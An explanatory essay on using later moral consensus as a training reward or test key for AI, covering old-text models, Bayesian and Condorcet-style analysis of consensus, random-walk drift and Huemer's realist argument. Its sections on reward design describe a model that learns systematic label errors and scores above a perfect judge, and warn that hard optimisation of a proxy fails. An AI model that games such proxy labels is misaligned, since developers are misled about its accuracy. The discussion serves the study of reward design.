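# Later moral consensus as a training signal for AI: progress or drift?

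## What it would mean to grade moral judgments by later agreement

Grading by later consensus is a proposal for training or testing artificial intelligence on moral questions. Developers would take a question on which opinion has changed and mark an answer right or wrong according to the view that later generations widely shared. The value of this retrospective label depends on why opinion changed, and philosophers, historians and psychologists disagree about that.

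Suppose that developers train a language model only on text written before the end of 1800, then ask it whether one person may own another. The model answers that ownership is permissible where the law allows it and the master is humane. Graded by the consensus of 2000, that answer scores 0, while the answer that slavery wrongs the enslaved person whatever the law allows scores 1. The old texts contain material for both answers, since abolitionism became a mainstream view in Britain during the 18th century, as the historian Christopher Brown discusses in an interview with 80,000 Hours. To score 1, the model would therefore have to judge the existing case against slavery to be the better one, but would not have to invent it.

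The 1800 cutoff is hypothetical, but existing models come close. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several models trained on old text, the earliest with a cutoff of 1875. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a model of classical Chinese, has a cutoff of 1840. It would be simpler to tell a modern model to assume an earlier cutoff, but its training data already includes later moral views. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn that such an instruction does not reliably remove what a model learned from later text.

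### Why philosophy has no answer key

Developers want such labels because of how they now train models to reason. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The program might run code against tests or compare a sum with the known answer. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* credits this method with the recent gains in mathematics and code. It also reports the view of Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, that models lean even more than people do towards short, easily checked tasks and are worse than people at philosophy.

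We can't check a forecast on the day someone makes it, but we can check it later. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance of happening by June, we will know in June whether it happened.

Ethics has neither. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic, groups mathematics with the natural sciences as fields with strong methods of evaluation. It contrasts them with "conceptual research", such as philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where people can only think a claim through and where humanity's record of consensus and clear progress is much weaker. His essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* then separates philosophy from the rest of that group. Predictions about the far future are hard to grade because the data arrive late, but we can grade short-run forecasts, or forecasts from long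 ago, and use the results to judge how well someone forecasts in general. In ethics the data never arrive. Carlsmith considers learning how ethical thinking changes and where consensus forms instead, but he says that whether the points of consensus are right is a different question, and that "they feel much less like 'ground truth'".

Grading the slavery item with the label from 2000 checks one moral judgment against another, made by people who had their own sources of error, whereas a resolved forecast is checked against the event it predicted. Developers could turn the item into a real forecast by asking the 1800 model whether most people in 2000 will condemn slavery. That question has a clear answer, but a model could get it right by extrapolating from the growth of antislavery societies, without any view on whether slavery is wrong.

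A reader commenting on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, argued that observations can raise or lower the probability of a claim even when none could settle it, and that moral progress generally happens in this way. The debate over slavery partly supports this view. Defenders of slavery made factual claims, for instance that the enslaved were content or incapable of governing themselves, and testimony could refute those claims. But testimony could not test the step from the facts to a moral verdict. Carlsmith's contrast therefore holds for direct feedback on moral conclusions, but less well for the factual premises behind them.

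The other available source of grades is the judgment of people alive now, which is known to have blind spots. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) uses the term "fuzzy tasks" for tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, so that errors go unnoticed. A panel of raters in 1800 would have approved some answers that raters today would reject. *Token and taboo* makes a related point about training models to be harmless by current norms. In America in 1850, it was taboo to call interracial relationships acceptable, and a model trained to respect the taboos of the time might have been worse at questioning that one. Later judges at least don't share the blind spots of the period they are grading, though they may well have others.

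### Progress, drift and three accounts of moral change

Moral progress is change in moral belief or practice that is an improvement by some standard other than recency. If being later were enough, every change would count as progress and every retrospective label would be correct by definition. Holden Karnofsky makes the same distinction in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, between ethics that has "improved" and ethics that has merely "changed". His standard is deliberately loose. A change may count as an improvement because it comes closer to an objective truth, because better knowledge and reasoning produced it, or for some other good reason.

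Drift, by contrast, is a change in moral belief that is not an improvement. Different kinds of drift damage the labels in different ways.

Drift can be random. *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) gives a simple model in which a culture's values are twenty-six numbers, A to Z, each between −1 and +1. One culture might hold racial equality at +0.8 and another at −0.3. On what Schwitzgebel calls the Random Walk Theory, these numbers change at random, and no position is hard to move away from. On the Arc of History Theory, they tend towards the best set, slowly and with reversals. If the right value of A is +0.8, cultures that start near it should stay near it, and cultures that start at −0.6 should rise slowly towards it.

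Drift can also have a direction. A government may spend two centuries teaching schoolchildren that obedience is the highest virtue, or a new industry may make an old prohibition too expensive to keep. Opinion then moves steadily one way and stays there, for reasons unrelated to whether the new view is correct. Schwitzgebel suggests surveying many cultures over centuries for steady trends and for values that societies rarely abandon. Such a survey could provide evidence against a random walk, but it couldn't distinguish progress from a steady push in the wrong direction, because both would produce the same trends and lasting values.

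Some people use "drift" to mean a change in values that makes a society less likely to survive, such as a norm against having children. This is separate from whether the new values are correct. A people that refused to enslave its neighbours might be conquered for it, and the refusal would still have been right. Survival still affects grading, because a later consensus comes from the cultures that lasted, so whatever helped them last has also influenced the labels.

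What a label based on later agreement could measure depends on what makes a moral judgment correct. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, slavery was wrong in 1800 even where everyone approved of it, and the consensus of 2000 is evidence of this only if the process that produced that consensus was sensitive to the truth. However, the magazine *The Philosopher* has set out several arguments against the statement that slavery was always wrong, including that a claim cannot be true before anyone knows it. Belief in moral progress does not require realism, and Hanno Sauer argues in *Moral Teleology* that realism cannot account for such progress.

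Constructivism is the view that moral correctness consists in what people would accept from a certain standpoint or after a certain procedure. For a constructivist, later agreement may come close to being the standard itself if people reached it by free argument, but not if a censor produced it. Carlsmith's "human-like philosophy", the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, is close to this view, though he leaves open whether there is also an objective answer.

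A debunking explanation accounts for why people hold a moral belief in a way that does not depend on the belief being true. The best-known kind is evolutionary. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, by Michael Dale and Bradford Saad, describes it as the argument that natural selection shaped at least some human values in a way that shows them to be epistemically defective. Debunking challenges the evidence for particular beliefs rather than competing with realism as a theory of what morality is, and it can be applied to the opinions of both 1800 and 2000.

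### The self-endorsement problem

Most people today would say that the abolition of slavery was progress, but their agreement adds little evidence that labels based on later moral consensus are correct. Schwitzgebel explains that anyone who accepts today's mainstream values will, almost by definition, judge them closer to correct than earlier ones. Someone who had grown up with the values of Sparta, or of a Virginia plantation before the Civil War, would say that our values had gone astray.

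The point can be put in terms of probability. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another to the extent that it was likelier under the first. Here the evidence is that people in 2000 approve of the values of 2000. The relevant ratio is

P(approval | progress) / P(approval | drift),

and both terms are close to 1, since people who had drifted to their values would approve of them too. A ratio of about 1 leaves the odds of progress where they were. This is no argument that history was drift. It removes one piece of evidence from the scale, and the graders of 2000 cannot put it back by reporting how confident they are.

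A commenter on Karnofsky's earlier essay *Future-proof ethics* argued that ancient Confucians, Jains or Buddhists would see present-day moral beliefs as a severe decline, and that we should expect to see our descendants' beliefs as a decline too. If so, grading by later consensus would require people today either to accept labels from 2200 that they find repugnant or to explain why the method worked up to 2000 and then stopped working.

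In earlier research cited by Yakura and colleagues, people consistently judged their contemporaries less kind and less honest than people of the past. This is compatible with favouring present norms, because a person can think that neighbours were kinder in 1930 and also that the norms of 1930 were worse. Yakura and colleagues had 240 participants talk with an AI model and then predict whether it would label various morally contested situations good, bad or neither. Some participants used a current model and others used talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931. Those who used talkie came away with a weaker belief in moral decline. A plausible reading is that they judged the moral views in the older texts by their own standards, which would be another case of self-endorsement.

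Karnofsky responded to the charge of circularity in a reply to commenters on the copy of *Moral progress vs the simple passage of time* at LessWrong, a discussion forum. He wrote that he had never claimed that today's society is morally better overall. He had asked readers to consider particular changes, such as the acceptance of homosexuality, and to notice that these seem to be more than the passage of time. That is enough to show that "progress" is a coherent idea, but the argument is still circular because the reader's sense that a particular change was good also comes from the present. Evidence that doesn't rely on that sense would have to come from how the change happened: whether people were free to reject the new view, whether they had corrected a factual mistake, and whether societies with different starting points arrived at the same place.

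### Reward, test, and choice of method

Developers could use retrospective labels in several ways, and a set of labels good enough for one purpose may be unfit for another.

The labels need to be most trustworthy when they are used as a training reward, because the developer adjusts the model until its answers match them. The model scores highest by giving whichever label is more likely on each question. If the labels contain scattered, unpredictable errors, the correct answer usually remains the more likely label, and training still works. If they err in a predictable direction, the best-scoring model learns the error too. Suppose the consensus had moved towards fewer restrictions on every graded question. A model that always chose the more permissive answer would then earn full marks, and it would keep giving permissive answers to questions where the restriction was justified. One of the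 LessWrong commenters raised a version of this worry about society at large, suggesting that a stand-in for moral truth may work well enough until people optimise hard for it. The same worry applies to reinforcement learning, which optimises hard by design.

Wrong labels do less harm in a test than in training, because they mislead the researcher about individual items but don't change the model. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) proposes a similar test outside ethics, which checks whether a model can arrive at inventions made after its cutoff. It repeats a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could have discovered general relativity. The slavery item is the moral counterpart, but a moral judgment can't be checked as directly as whether a helicopter flies.

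Two practical faults would distort the score. First, later text gets into the corpus, for example through a modern editor's introduction to an old book. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had picked up details about the United Nations, and a modern introduction to a slave narrative could likewise supply the answer about slavery. Second, the model may simply repeat its sources. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. One of them, given a period phrase about "the Jewish question", continued with a stock antisemitic figure of the time. A low score on slavery might similarly reflect how many defences of slavery were in the corpus and reveal little about the model's reasoning. Comparing a model's answers before and after it has worked through the opposing arguments would be more informative than a single score.

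The labels could also help developers choose between methods of reasoning. Karnofsky's *Future-proof ethics* does this informally. It considers which ethical system would reliably have been ahead of its time, and examines a combination of utilitarianism with moral concern for every being that can feel. *Can AI do philosophy?*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, describes a more systematic plan from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several AIs that reason by different rules, such as giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then put the unverifiable questions to the one that did best. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the right way to reason about physics may be wrong for morals. Using past moral questions with retrospective labels would make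 the test more relevant to moral reasoning, but the answers would be less certain.

Choosing a method can tolerate a fairly bad key. Take yes-or-no questions, a method that is right on a share a of them, and labels that are wrong on a share e, with the two kinds of error unrelated. The method then agrees with the labels on a share

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

of the questions. With a fifth of the labels wrong, a method that is right 90% of the time agrees with them 74% of the time, and a method that is right 70% of the time agrees 62% of the time. Both scores are too low, but the better method still comes first, and it will on average as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Everything rests on the errors being unrelated. A method that did nothing except predict where opinion was heading, and did it perfectly, would agree with the same labels 100% of the time while being right on only 80%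 of the questions, and it would beat the method that was right on 90%.

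## What agreement and change over time can show, in theory

Later consensus on a moral claim is evidence for the claim if people would have been less likely to reach it had the claim been false. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(consensus if true) / P(consensus if false)

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is above 1 for a truth-tracking process.

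The breadth of a moral consensus is a poor guide to its value as evidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose a society argues freely about whether creditors may imprison debtors, and that such argument ends in wide agreement that the practice is wrong with probability 0.6 if it is wrong and 0.2 if it is not. Agreement is then three times as likely if the practice is wrong, so someone who was 50% confident that it is wrong should become 75% confident. In a neighbouring country, the government teaches in every school that the practice is wrong and jails anyone who disputes it. This produces wide agreement with probability 0.9 whether or not the practice is wrong. Agreement is more likely there than under free argument, but it gives the same person no reason to move from 50%.

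Failure to agree is also informative, but only where people could have agreed freely. If the free society never reaches a consensus, the ratio is 0.4/0.8 and the odds halve. If the coercive government fails to produce one, the ratio is 0.1/0.1 and the odds stay the same.

Often nobody knows how a consensus arose. Suppose free argument and coercion were equally likely beforehand. The probability of consensus is then 0.75 if the claim is true and 0.55 if it is false, a ratio of only about 1.4. Coercion produces consensus more often than free argument does, so seeing a consensus raises the probability of coercion, here from 50% to 69%. A developer who labels old questions by later agreement, without asking how people came to agree, gets labels that are about this weak as evidence of the truth.

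The 0.6 and the 0.2 have to be argued for from the history, since Bayes' rule does not supply them, and a sceptic about moral knowledge will reply that the two numbers are equal for every process. The calculation also works only if "true" means something other than "agreed on later". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out, for a related family of results, that this does not require moral realism. A constructivist can use the same mathematics if whatever fixes correctness is in place before people decide.

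### Independence

If ten societies each argued the question through independently, and each one's conclusion had a likelihood ratio of 3, together they would multiply the odds by 3^10, or 59,049. If one society argued it through and the other nine copied its conclusion, the odds would only triple, as they would with the first society alone.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proves the point for a guru and his followers. Let X be the guru, Y a follower and H the claim they both believe. The ratio for the two beliefs together is the ratio for X's belief alone, multiplied by

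P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

For a blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so the fraction is 1 and his agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of a follower who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, if he is just as likely to agree when the guru is mistaken as when the guru is right.

Most borrowing between societies is less complete than this. Suppose that each of the nine later societies copies the first with probability 0.9 and otherwise judges independently, with the same probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 as before. Each later society's agreement then multiplies the odds by 0.96/0.92, or about 1.04, and all ten societies together give a ratio of 4.4. If the later societies copy only half the time, the ratio is 40, still far below the 59,049 for ten independent societies.

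However, people can be influenced by others without just copying them. Goldman allows that a second believer adds evidence if she listens to the first one's reasons, thinks of objections he never considered and finds that they fail. By that standard, a country that adopted abolitionism from foreign pamphlets after a real dispute at home provides some further evidence that slavery is wrong, while a colony that changed its law because an imperial parliament told it to provides none.

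Scott Alexander's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) uses neckties to illustrate how agreement can come from copying. Important people wear them in France, Russia, China and Nigeria, but nobody concludes that a dozen civilisations each discovered the correct thing to wear. One speaker in the dialogue then asks whether India's parliamentary democracy really developed independently of Britain's.

The best-known theorem on the value of agreement comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. It concerns a group that decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote. It assumes that each voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of each other. The majority's chance of being right then grows with the number of voters and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of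 the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

Keeping voters apart does not make them independent in the sense that Condorcet needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several common causes that can correlate the votes of people who never meet, including shared evidence and shared concepts. If every juror hears the same lying witness, they will tend to err together. A more realistic version of the theorem therefore treats voters as independent only once we hold their shared circumstances fixed, and assumes that circumstances favour the truth more often than they mislead. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right then approaches

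P(circumstances favour the truth) + ½ P(circumstances favour neither side).

Suppose that shared circumstances lead people towards the right answer on 70% of moral questions, towards the wrong one on 20%, and neither way on 10%. A majority of a billion people would be right on 75% of the questions (the 70% plus half of the 10%), and adding another billion people would not raise that figure. These circumstances might be a scripture, a legal tradition or an economy that depends on cheap labour, and they can last for centuries.

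*Independent opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) distinguishes four notions of independence, and which one we should ask for depends on the causal network through which people influence each other. Even good influence can make a majority less reliable. Suppose 101 voters, judging independently, would each be right 60% of the time. If they all follow a leader who is right 80% of the time, each becomes a better judge, but the majority's chance of being right falls from 98% to 80%. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) argues along these lines that a reliable opinion leader can make Condorcet's theorem fail. An admired moral reformer could likewise improve what most people believe while making their agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

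### Random walks and attractors

We can also look at how opinion changed over time. In Schwitzgebel's model of twenty-six values, an arc of history would produce two patterns that a random walk would not: values that societies seldom abandon, and trends that run the same way in different cultures. He would check, for example, whether norms of sexual purity have relaxed across cultures or merely loosen and tighten, and whether societies that come to value democratic representation keep valuing it.

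A simple regression separates the possibilities. It fits Δx = a + bx + noise across many societies, where x is a society's position on one value and Δx is its change over the next period.

| Pattern | a | b | What the societies do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0 | 0 | Wander apart with no common direction |
| Steady push | not 0 | 0 | Move the same way without drawing closer |
| Attraction to a value m, at rate k | km | −k | Fall if above m, rise if below it |
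| Entrenchment | any | above 0 | Move away from a middle position |

Convergence, meaning falling disagreement, is expected if societies are drawn toward a particular value, but not if they are steadily pushed in one direction. The strongest evidence of attraction would be societies approaching the same value from both sides. They can't do this when the value is at the end of the scale, such as total rejection of slavery, because they can approach it only from below.

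Attraction could also be too slow to see. If a society started at −0.6 and was drawn toward +0.8, closing 5% of the remaining gap each decade, it would on average reach −0.04 after one century and +0.30 after two. Random steps could easily hide such a weak pull.

A value that changes by chance can also appear to follow an arc. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post described a random walk with momentum, in which a value first moves in a random direction and then tends to keep going that way, so its path looks purposeful. Schwitzgebel replied that this is why comparing cultures may be a better test than studying the history of one, since different cultures should gather momentum in different directions. That test requires the cultures to be independent, so it fails if they copied each other.

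The other pattern comes from measurement error. If a record overstates a society's position at one date, the next record will probably be lower even if nothing changed. With true variance V across societies and error variance v, a pure random walk gives an apparent slope of

b = −v / (V + v).

Errors in measuring societies' values can make the societies seem to converge when they aren't converging. If the variance of those errors (v) is a quarter of the true variance between societies (V), societies seem to close a fifth of their distance from the average in every period. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) derives this bias for the beliefs of AI agents. It would be worse for a historian who has to reconstruct twelfth-century values from sermons and law codes, because the errors would be larger.

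Now consider how a random walk looks to people who live at the end of it. Let x_t be a value at time t and T the present. The difference x_T − x_t is the sum of the T − t steps in between. If the steps are independent, with mean zero and variance s², their variances add, so the expected squared distance from the present is

E[(x_T − x_t)²] = (T − t)s².

If values drift at random, the expected squared distance between values at time t and values at a later time T shrinks steadily to zero as t approaches T. People who measure past generations by their squared distance from present values will therefore find, on average, that history has moved toward those values at a constant rate. With 26 independent values, each drifting with a variance of 0.01 per decade, the expected total squared distance from 2000 is 5.2 in 1800, 2.6 in 1900 and 0.26 in 1990.

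A random walk appears to approach present values more steadily when more values are included. For a single value, the standard deviation of the squared distance is larger than its expected value, so the apparent approach is ragged. For 26 values, it is about 28% of the expected value if the steps follow a normal distribution. A random walk would therefore produce a long list of moral questions on which people in the past were further from our views than people are today. People in 1800 could have drawn up a similar list about the two centuries before them.

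We can avoid this illusion by choosing how to measure progress before looking at the data. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Michael Huemer argues that the liberal trend reveals moral truth. He says the trend is not a random walk, since the changes are long-lasting and fit together. The endpoint effect can't explain why many separate changes share a direction that we could have described in advance, such as less violence. But ruling out a random walk doesn't show what caused the trend.

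Suppose societies become more tolerant as they grow rich, for reasons unrelated to whether tolerance is right. Countries that grew rich would approach the same level of tolerance and stay there while they remained rich, so both of Schwitzgebel's signs would be present. After publishing the test, Schwitzgebel added a reader's suggestion of a theory called "Capitalist Dominance", which holds that history has a direction, but not a moral one.

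Alexander gives a comparable case from clothing. The rulers of France and China now dress far more plainly than Louis XIV and the Yongle Emperor did. One explanation is that ornate dress signalled wealth until industry let the middle class afford it. The trend is worldwide and has a direction, but it isn't evidence of how people ought to dress. He also imagines Huemer writing in 1750, after European states had been acquiring colonies for three centuries, and concluding that colonialism was an objective moral truth.

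Testing whether moral views follow wealth or truth would require cases where wealth and open argument did not occur together. If wealth drives the change, a society that becomes poor should drift back towards its earlier views, and a rich one should liberalise even where nobody hears the arguments. If argument drives it, a poor society with open debate should change early. A correlation with wealth does not settle this by itself, because money also pays for schools and for time to think. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the change supports the new view, depends on whether people who grew rich would have reached a different view if the truth had been different.

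### Should moral learning produce a trend?

Robin Hanson argues in *Testing Moral Progress* that a steady trend in moral opinion counts against moral learning, although so far it has looked like something learning would produce. Hanson, an economist who favours wealth as the explanation, was replying to Huemer. He assumed that societies learn moral truth rationally and drew several predictions. Moral beliefs should change fastest when relevant information arrives fastest. People who know what others believe should learn from them, so learning should be worldwide and should explain little of the difference between countries at any one time. Finally, a rational learner's expectations should follow a random walk, but moral opinion has recently shown steady trends.

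If you know that you will be more convinced next year, you already have a reason to be more convinced today. In the debtors' prison example, a person who is 50% confident assigns a probability of 0.4 to a free society reaching consensus, which would raise her confidence to 75%, and 0.6 to it failing to, which would lower her confidence to 33%. Her expected confidence is 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 33%, or 50%, the same as her current confidence.

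Statisticians call this the martingale property, and we can test for it without knowing the right answers. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had language models reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and whether a conference would accept academic papers. A second model rated the belief expressed before and after the reasoning. The researchers then regressed the change on the starting belief, as in the table above but with beliefs in place of values. They found widespread entrenchment, with models tending to move further in the direction they already leaned. Where answers were available, more entrenchment was associated with lower accuracy. Their score is the slope b, so it would miss the kind of push Hanson objects to, which moves every belief the same way and appears only in a.

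A perfect learner and an aimless drifter therefore both have a and b equal to zero, but they differ in how much they move. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) sets out the result that a Bayesian's expected movement must equal the expected fall in her uncertainty. For a yes-or-no claim held with probability p, movement is the sum of squared changes in p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). Someone at 30% has uncertainty of 0.21, so she should expect no more than 0.21 of movement in total, however long she lives. A swing from 30% to 70% and back produces 0.32. One such swing could be bad luck, but if opinion on many questions swung like this, the people holding it would not be learning rationally. The same result makes Hanson's prediction about rates testable, because people should become much more certain during periods of rapid change.

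The evidence doesn't clearly contradict that prediction. According to Huemer, moral opinion has changed especially fast in the last two centuries, and someone who attributes the change to learning can point to the spread of literacy and cheap print over the same period. The objection about trends needs a fuller answer.

The martingale property describes what the learner expects, but a historian who already knows the truth should expect something else. If imprisoning debtors really is wrong, the person in the example will end at 75% with probability 0.6 and at 33% with probability 0.4, an average of 58%. Belief in true claims therefore does rise on average, but the rise should be uneven. If evidence arrives in many small, normally distributed pieces, the logarithm of the odds has a variance equal to twice its average gain. Going from 50% to 99% is a gain of 4.6, with a standard deviation of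 3.0, so a typical path would include serious reversals. A smooth rise over two centuries would be odd for a single rational learner, and odder still on many separate questions at once, unless they all depended on one underlying question, such as whether everyone's interests count equally.

A society, though, is made up of many learners, who can hear the same argument at different times. Suppose a sound argument against debtors' prisons persuades nearly everyone who understands it, and people hear it from those it has already persuaded. At the start, 1% of the population accepts it, and the odds double every decade. The share is 7% after 30 years, 24% after 50, 56% after 70 and 91% after a century. Public opinion follows a smooth, predictable curve, even though no one could have predicted their own change of mind before hearing the argument. Knowledge spreading through a population can therefore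 produce the steady trend that Hanson says rational learning should not produce.

This reply conflicts with his prediction about learning from others. Someone who knows that nearly everyone who has considered the argument accepts it has strong evidence even before hearing it, and should change her mind at once. For the trend to last a century, people must be unaware of what others have concluded or have reason to discount it. Villagers in 1750 could plausibly have been unaware, but that is much less plausible for newspaper readers in 1990, who could follow opinion polls from other countries. It might still have been rational for those readers to hold back if they believed that the people who had changed their minds were copying each other, but then the agreement was poor evidence for them, as it is for us.

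Diffusion produces the same curve for a bad argument that people find persuasive, or for a fashion in clothing. So the reply shows that a steady trend is compatible with moral learning, but not that the trend is evidence of it. For that we would need to know whether the argument would have spread equally well if it had been unsound.

### Random and systematic errors in the labels

All of this determines what kind of mistakes retrospective labels will contain, which matters more than how many there are. Suppose developers train a model on 1,000 past moral questions, 800 of which are labelled correctly. The questions fall into four recognisable types of 250 each, with one correct answer per type, and the model learns to give whichever answer most labels of that type support.

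If the 200 errors are random, each type has about 200 correct labels and 50 wrong ones, so the model learns the correct answer for all four types. Suppose instead that all the errors fall in one type, say questions on which the right answer would have cost the majority money. That type has 200 wrong labels and 50 correct ones, so the model learns the wrong answer and applies it to all 250 questions, including the 50 that were labeled correctly.

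| | Random errors | Errors in one type |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Trained model's answers that are correct | 100% | 75% |
| Trained model's agreement with the labels | 80% | 95% |
| A perfect moral judge's agreement with the labels | 80% | 80% |

When the errors are in one type of question, the model is less accurate than its training data, but it scores 15 points higher than a perfect judge on the developers' test. More questions of the same kind would not help, because they make the majority label in each type more certain, which corrects random error but reinforces systematic error.

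Using labels from several societies would help only to the extent that the societies make independent errors. If three consensuses are each wrong on 20% of questions, and their errors are unrelated, the majority of the three is wrong on about 10%. If all three reflect the same economic interest, so they are wrong on the same questions, the majority is still wrong on 20%. Developers who distrusted the labels for the fourth type of question could drop them and keep 750 correct labels, but the model would then have no guidance on the questions where majorities had the most to gain from being wrong.

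## The realist case: convergence as discovery

If people slowly find out moral truths, later consensus should contain fewer errors than earlier consensus, at least on average. The philosopher Michael Huemer defends this view in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, published in 2016. He is replying to sceptics who think that emotion, culture and natural selection produce all our moral beliefs, so that we could not know moral truths even if there were any. His argument runs roughly as follows:

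1. Over several centuries, opinion in nearly every society has moved in a liberal direction on many issues.
2. These changes all fit one coherent outlook.
3. Explanations that appeal to genes, culture or chance either fail or require large coincidences.
4. If liberal values are roughly correct, and people have some ability to recognise moral truths, we should expect a trend like this.
5. The best explanation of the trend is therefore that people are slowly finding out that liberal values are correct.

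### The trend and its rivals

Huemer calls someone a liberal if they treat persons as moral equals, respect the dignity of the individual and oppose gratuitous coercion and violence. He thinks nearly every ethicist today is a liberal in this sense, but most people in history were not.

Huemer's evidence covers war, murder, slavery, torture, execution, racial segregation, women's suffrage, democracy and colonial rule. The European murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Every country has now outlawed slavery. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half were by 2010. Some of these figures describe behaviour rather than belief. Huemer grants that many things reduced violence, but he argues that values changed too. In 1804 the sitting American vice president killed a former treasury secretary in a duel over disparaging remarks,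 which would be unthinkable among respected politicians now.

Huemer argues that natural selection doesn't explain the rise of liberal values. If these values helped our ancestors leave more descendants, they should have spread long before recorded history. If they didn't help, selection can explain why past societies were illiberal, but not why present ones are liberal. If they began to help only recently, liberals must have been having more children than their opponents, and he sees no sign that American racists started having smaller families in the 1960s. He also considers a gene that makes people liberal when they are rich and safe, but points out that the aristocrats of the past were rich and safe and did much of the oppressing.

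Culture can change faster than genes, and most of us learned from our culture that slavery is wrong. Huemer asks why the culture changed. Lincoln freed slaves partly to win a war, but that doesn't explain abolition in countries that had no such war. Perhaps slavery ended because it suited farming better than industry, but then we would need separate explanations for women's suffrage, the end of judicial torture, and other reforms. It would also be a coincidence that all these causes changed moral views in the same direction.

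This is a good argument against explaining each change separately. It is weaker against a single cause that changes a general attitude, such as willingness to see strangers as equals, because a shift in it would move opinion on all nine issues at once. Jeroen Hopster's *Explaining historical moral convergence* (2019) proposes several candidates for such a cause that don't involve moral truth, including economic convergence and the cooperation problems of a globalising world.

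### Reformers and followers

Huemer thinks we recognise moral truths with the same general capacity we use in mathematics. Emotion, self-interest and upbringing interfere with it, more in some people than in others. People also find it much easier to depart slightly from their society's beliefs than to depart radically from them. So in a society with badly mistaken norms, the least biased people will see some of the errors and take a position a little closer to the truth.

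His example is John Locke, who argued in the 17th century that Christians should not persecute members of other religions. Locke still refused to tolerate atheists because he thought promises and oaths could not bind them. Once people had accepted toleration among believers, a later generation could extend it to everyone.

Others follow the reformers for two reasons. Reformers tend to argue better, since it took above-average rationality to recognize that the prevailing norm was wrong. They also tend to hold influential positions, as writers, professors or political leaders, because the same intelligence and reflectiveness lead to those jobs.

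The second reason does not support the account by itself, as Huemer's own quotations suggest. To show that people used to admire war, he cites Nietzsche, Henry Adams and Zola, all talented and influential writers. He also quotes Aristotle, the leading logician of antiquity, defending the capture of slaves. Influential people spread errors as well as truths, so the account depends on the claim that less biased people hold truer moral views. That claim can be tested, because if moral insight comes from the same capacity as mathematics, people who adopt a reform early should also do better than their opponents on unrelated questions with checkable answers.

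The timing is harder to explain. Sauer objects that people could reason, and influential people argued against bias, long before the recent liberal shifts. Huemer can reply that each generation takes only a small step. But small steps would produce a steady trend, or one that slows as fewer errors remain, and Huemer says the trend has accelerated over the last two centuries. He needs something else to explain the acceleration, such as the spread of literacy and cheap print.

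Huemer accepts that moral facts don't cause events, so he must also say how an injustice can explain anything. He answers that moral facts can make events predictable. Moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is seriously unjust, so people would probably come to see it as unjust. People tend to abolish what they see as seriously unjust, so they would probably abolish slavery. The reasoning is valid in outline, but sceptics reject its first premise. Huemer supports that premise by comparing ethics with mathematics, where we have knowledge even though the facts don't cause our beliefs. However, mathematics has methods of checking answers that ethics lacks.

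The philosopher Michael Smith appealed to convergence in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He held that people have a reason to do something if everyone would want it done in those circumstances once they were fully rational. He said that moral argument tends to bring people to agreement, which gives us some reason to expect that fully rational people would agree. He pointed to past debates, such as those over slavery and women's rights, that had once seemed as intractable as the disputes of his own day.

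Smith relies only on agreement that people reached by arguing, while Huemer counts any liberal change as evidence, however it came about. If a victorious army imposes abolition, Huemer counts it, but it supports Smith's argument only to the extent that the defeated side was later persuaded.

Smith has more trouble explaining why agreement that slavery was wrong took so long. Sauer quotes his later claim, from 2000, that people who have a full description of an act can work out whether it was right just by thinking about it. Slaveholders knew in detail what slavery involved, yet thinking about it did not lead them to see that it was wrong. Huemer at least offers an explanation for this failure.

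### Did societies converge?

Huemer's first step requires only that societies changed in the same direction, but his comparison with science also requires that early societies held a wide variety of beliefs and later ones came to agree. He says this happens in subjects with objective answers. For example, ancient Egyptians and the Iroquois had different stories about the origin of the earth, and geologists in both places now give the same account. He expects the same pattern in ethics.

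The history of slavery doesn't follow that pattern, because by his own description societies widely accepted slavery at the start. Suppose a share p of countries has abolished it. The chance that two countries picked at random have different laws is about

2p(1 − p),

which is 0 when no country has abolished slavery, rises to 50% when half have, and returns to 0 when all have. The world moved from one agreement to another. For democracy the same formula gives 0 in 1800 and about 50% in 2010, which is as high as it can go. Huemer's figures therefore show disagreement about government rising over two centuries.

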